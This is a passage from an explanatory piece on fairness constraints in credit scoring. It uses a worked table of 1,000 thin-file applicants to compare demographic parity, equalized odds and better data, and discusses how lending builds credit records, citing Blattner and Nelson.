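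| Policy for the 1,000 thin-file applicants | Approved | Expected defaults | Good risks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Demographic parity with the same data | 500 | 125 | 250 |
| Data as good as for thick files | 500 | 25 | 0 |

Demographic parity gives thin-file applicants the same number of loans, but the lender has to choose the recipients at random. Half of those who would repay are still turned down, and there are five times as many defaults as with better data. Equalized odds is worse here, because the lender could meet it only by making its decisions about thick-file applicants as uninformative as the lottery, which approves future repayers and future defaulters at the same rate.

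A fairness constraint can help when a lender has good information but misuses it. For example, if a model deducts points for a postcode that does not help predict repayment, the constraint can remove that deduction without reducing accuracy. Before choosing a constraint, a lender should compare its model's accuracy at different levels of socioeconomic status, as well as its approval rates.

Constraints might also improve the data over time, because people who get loans build credit records. Blattner and Nelson warn of the reverse, that people who can't borrow never build the records that would let them borrow later. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some people with relatively low scores to learn who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. In the example, this would give 375 thin-file borrowers a record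 of repayment. It would also leave 125 with a default on file, which would make their next loan harder to get.
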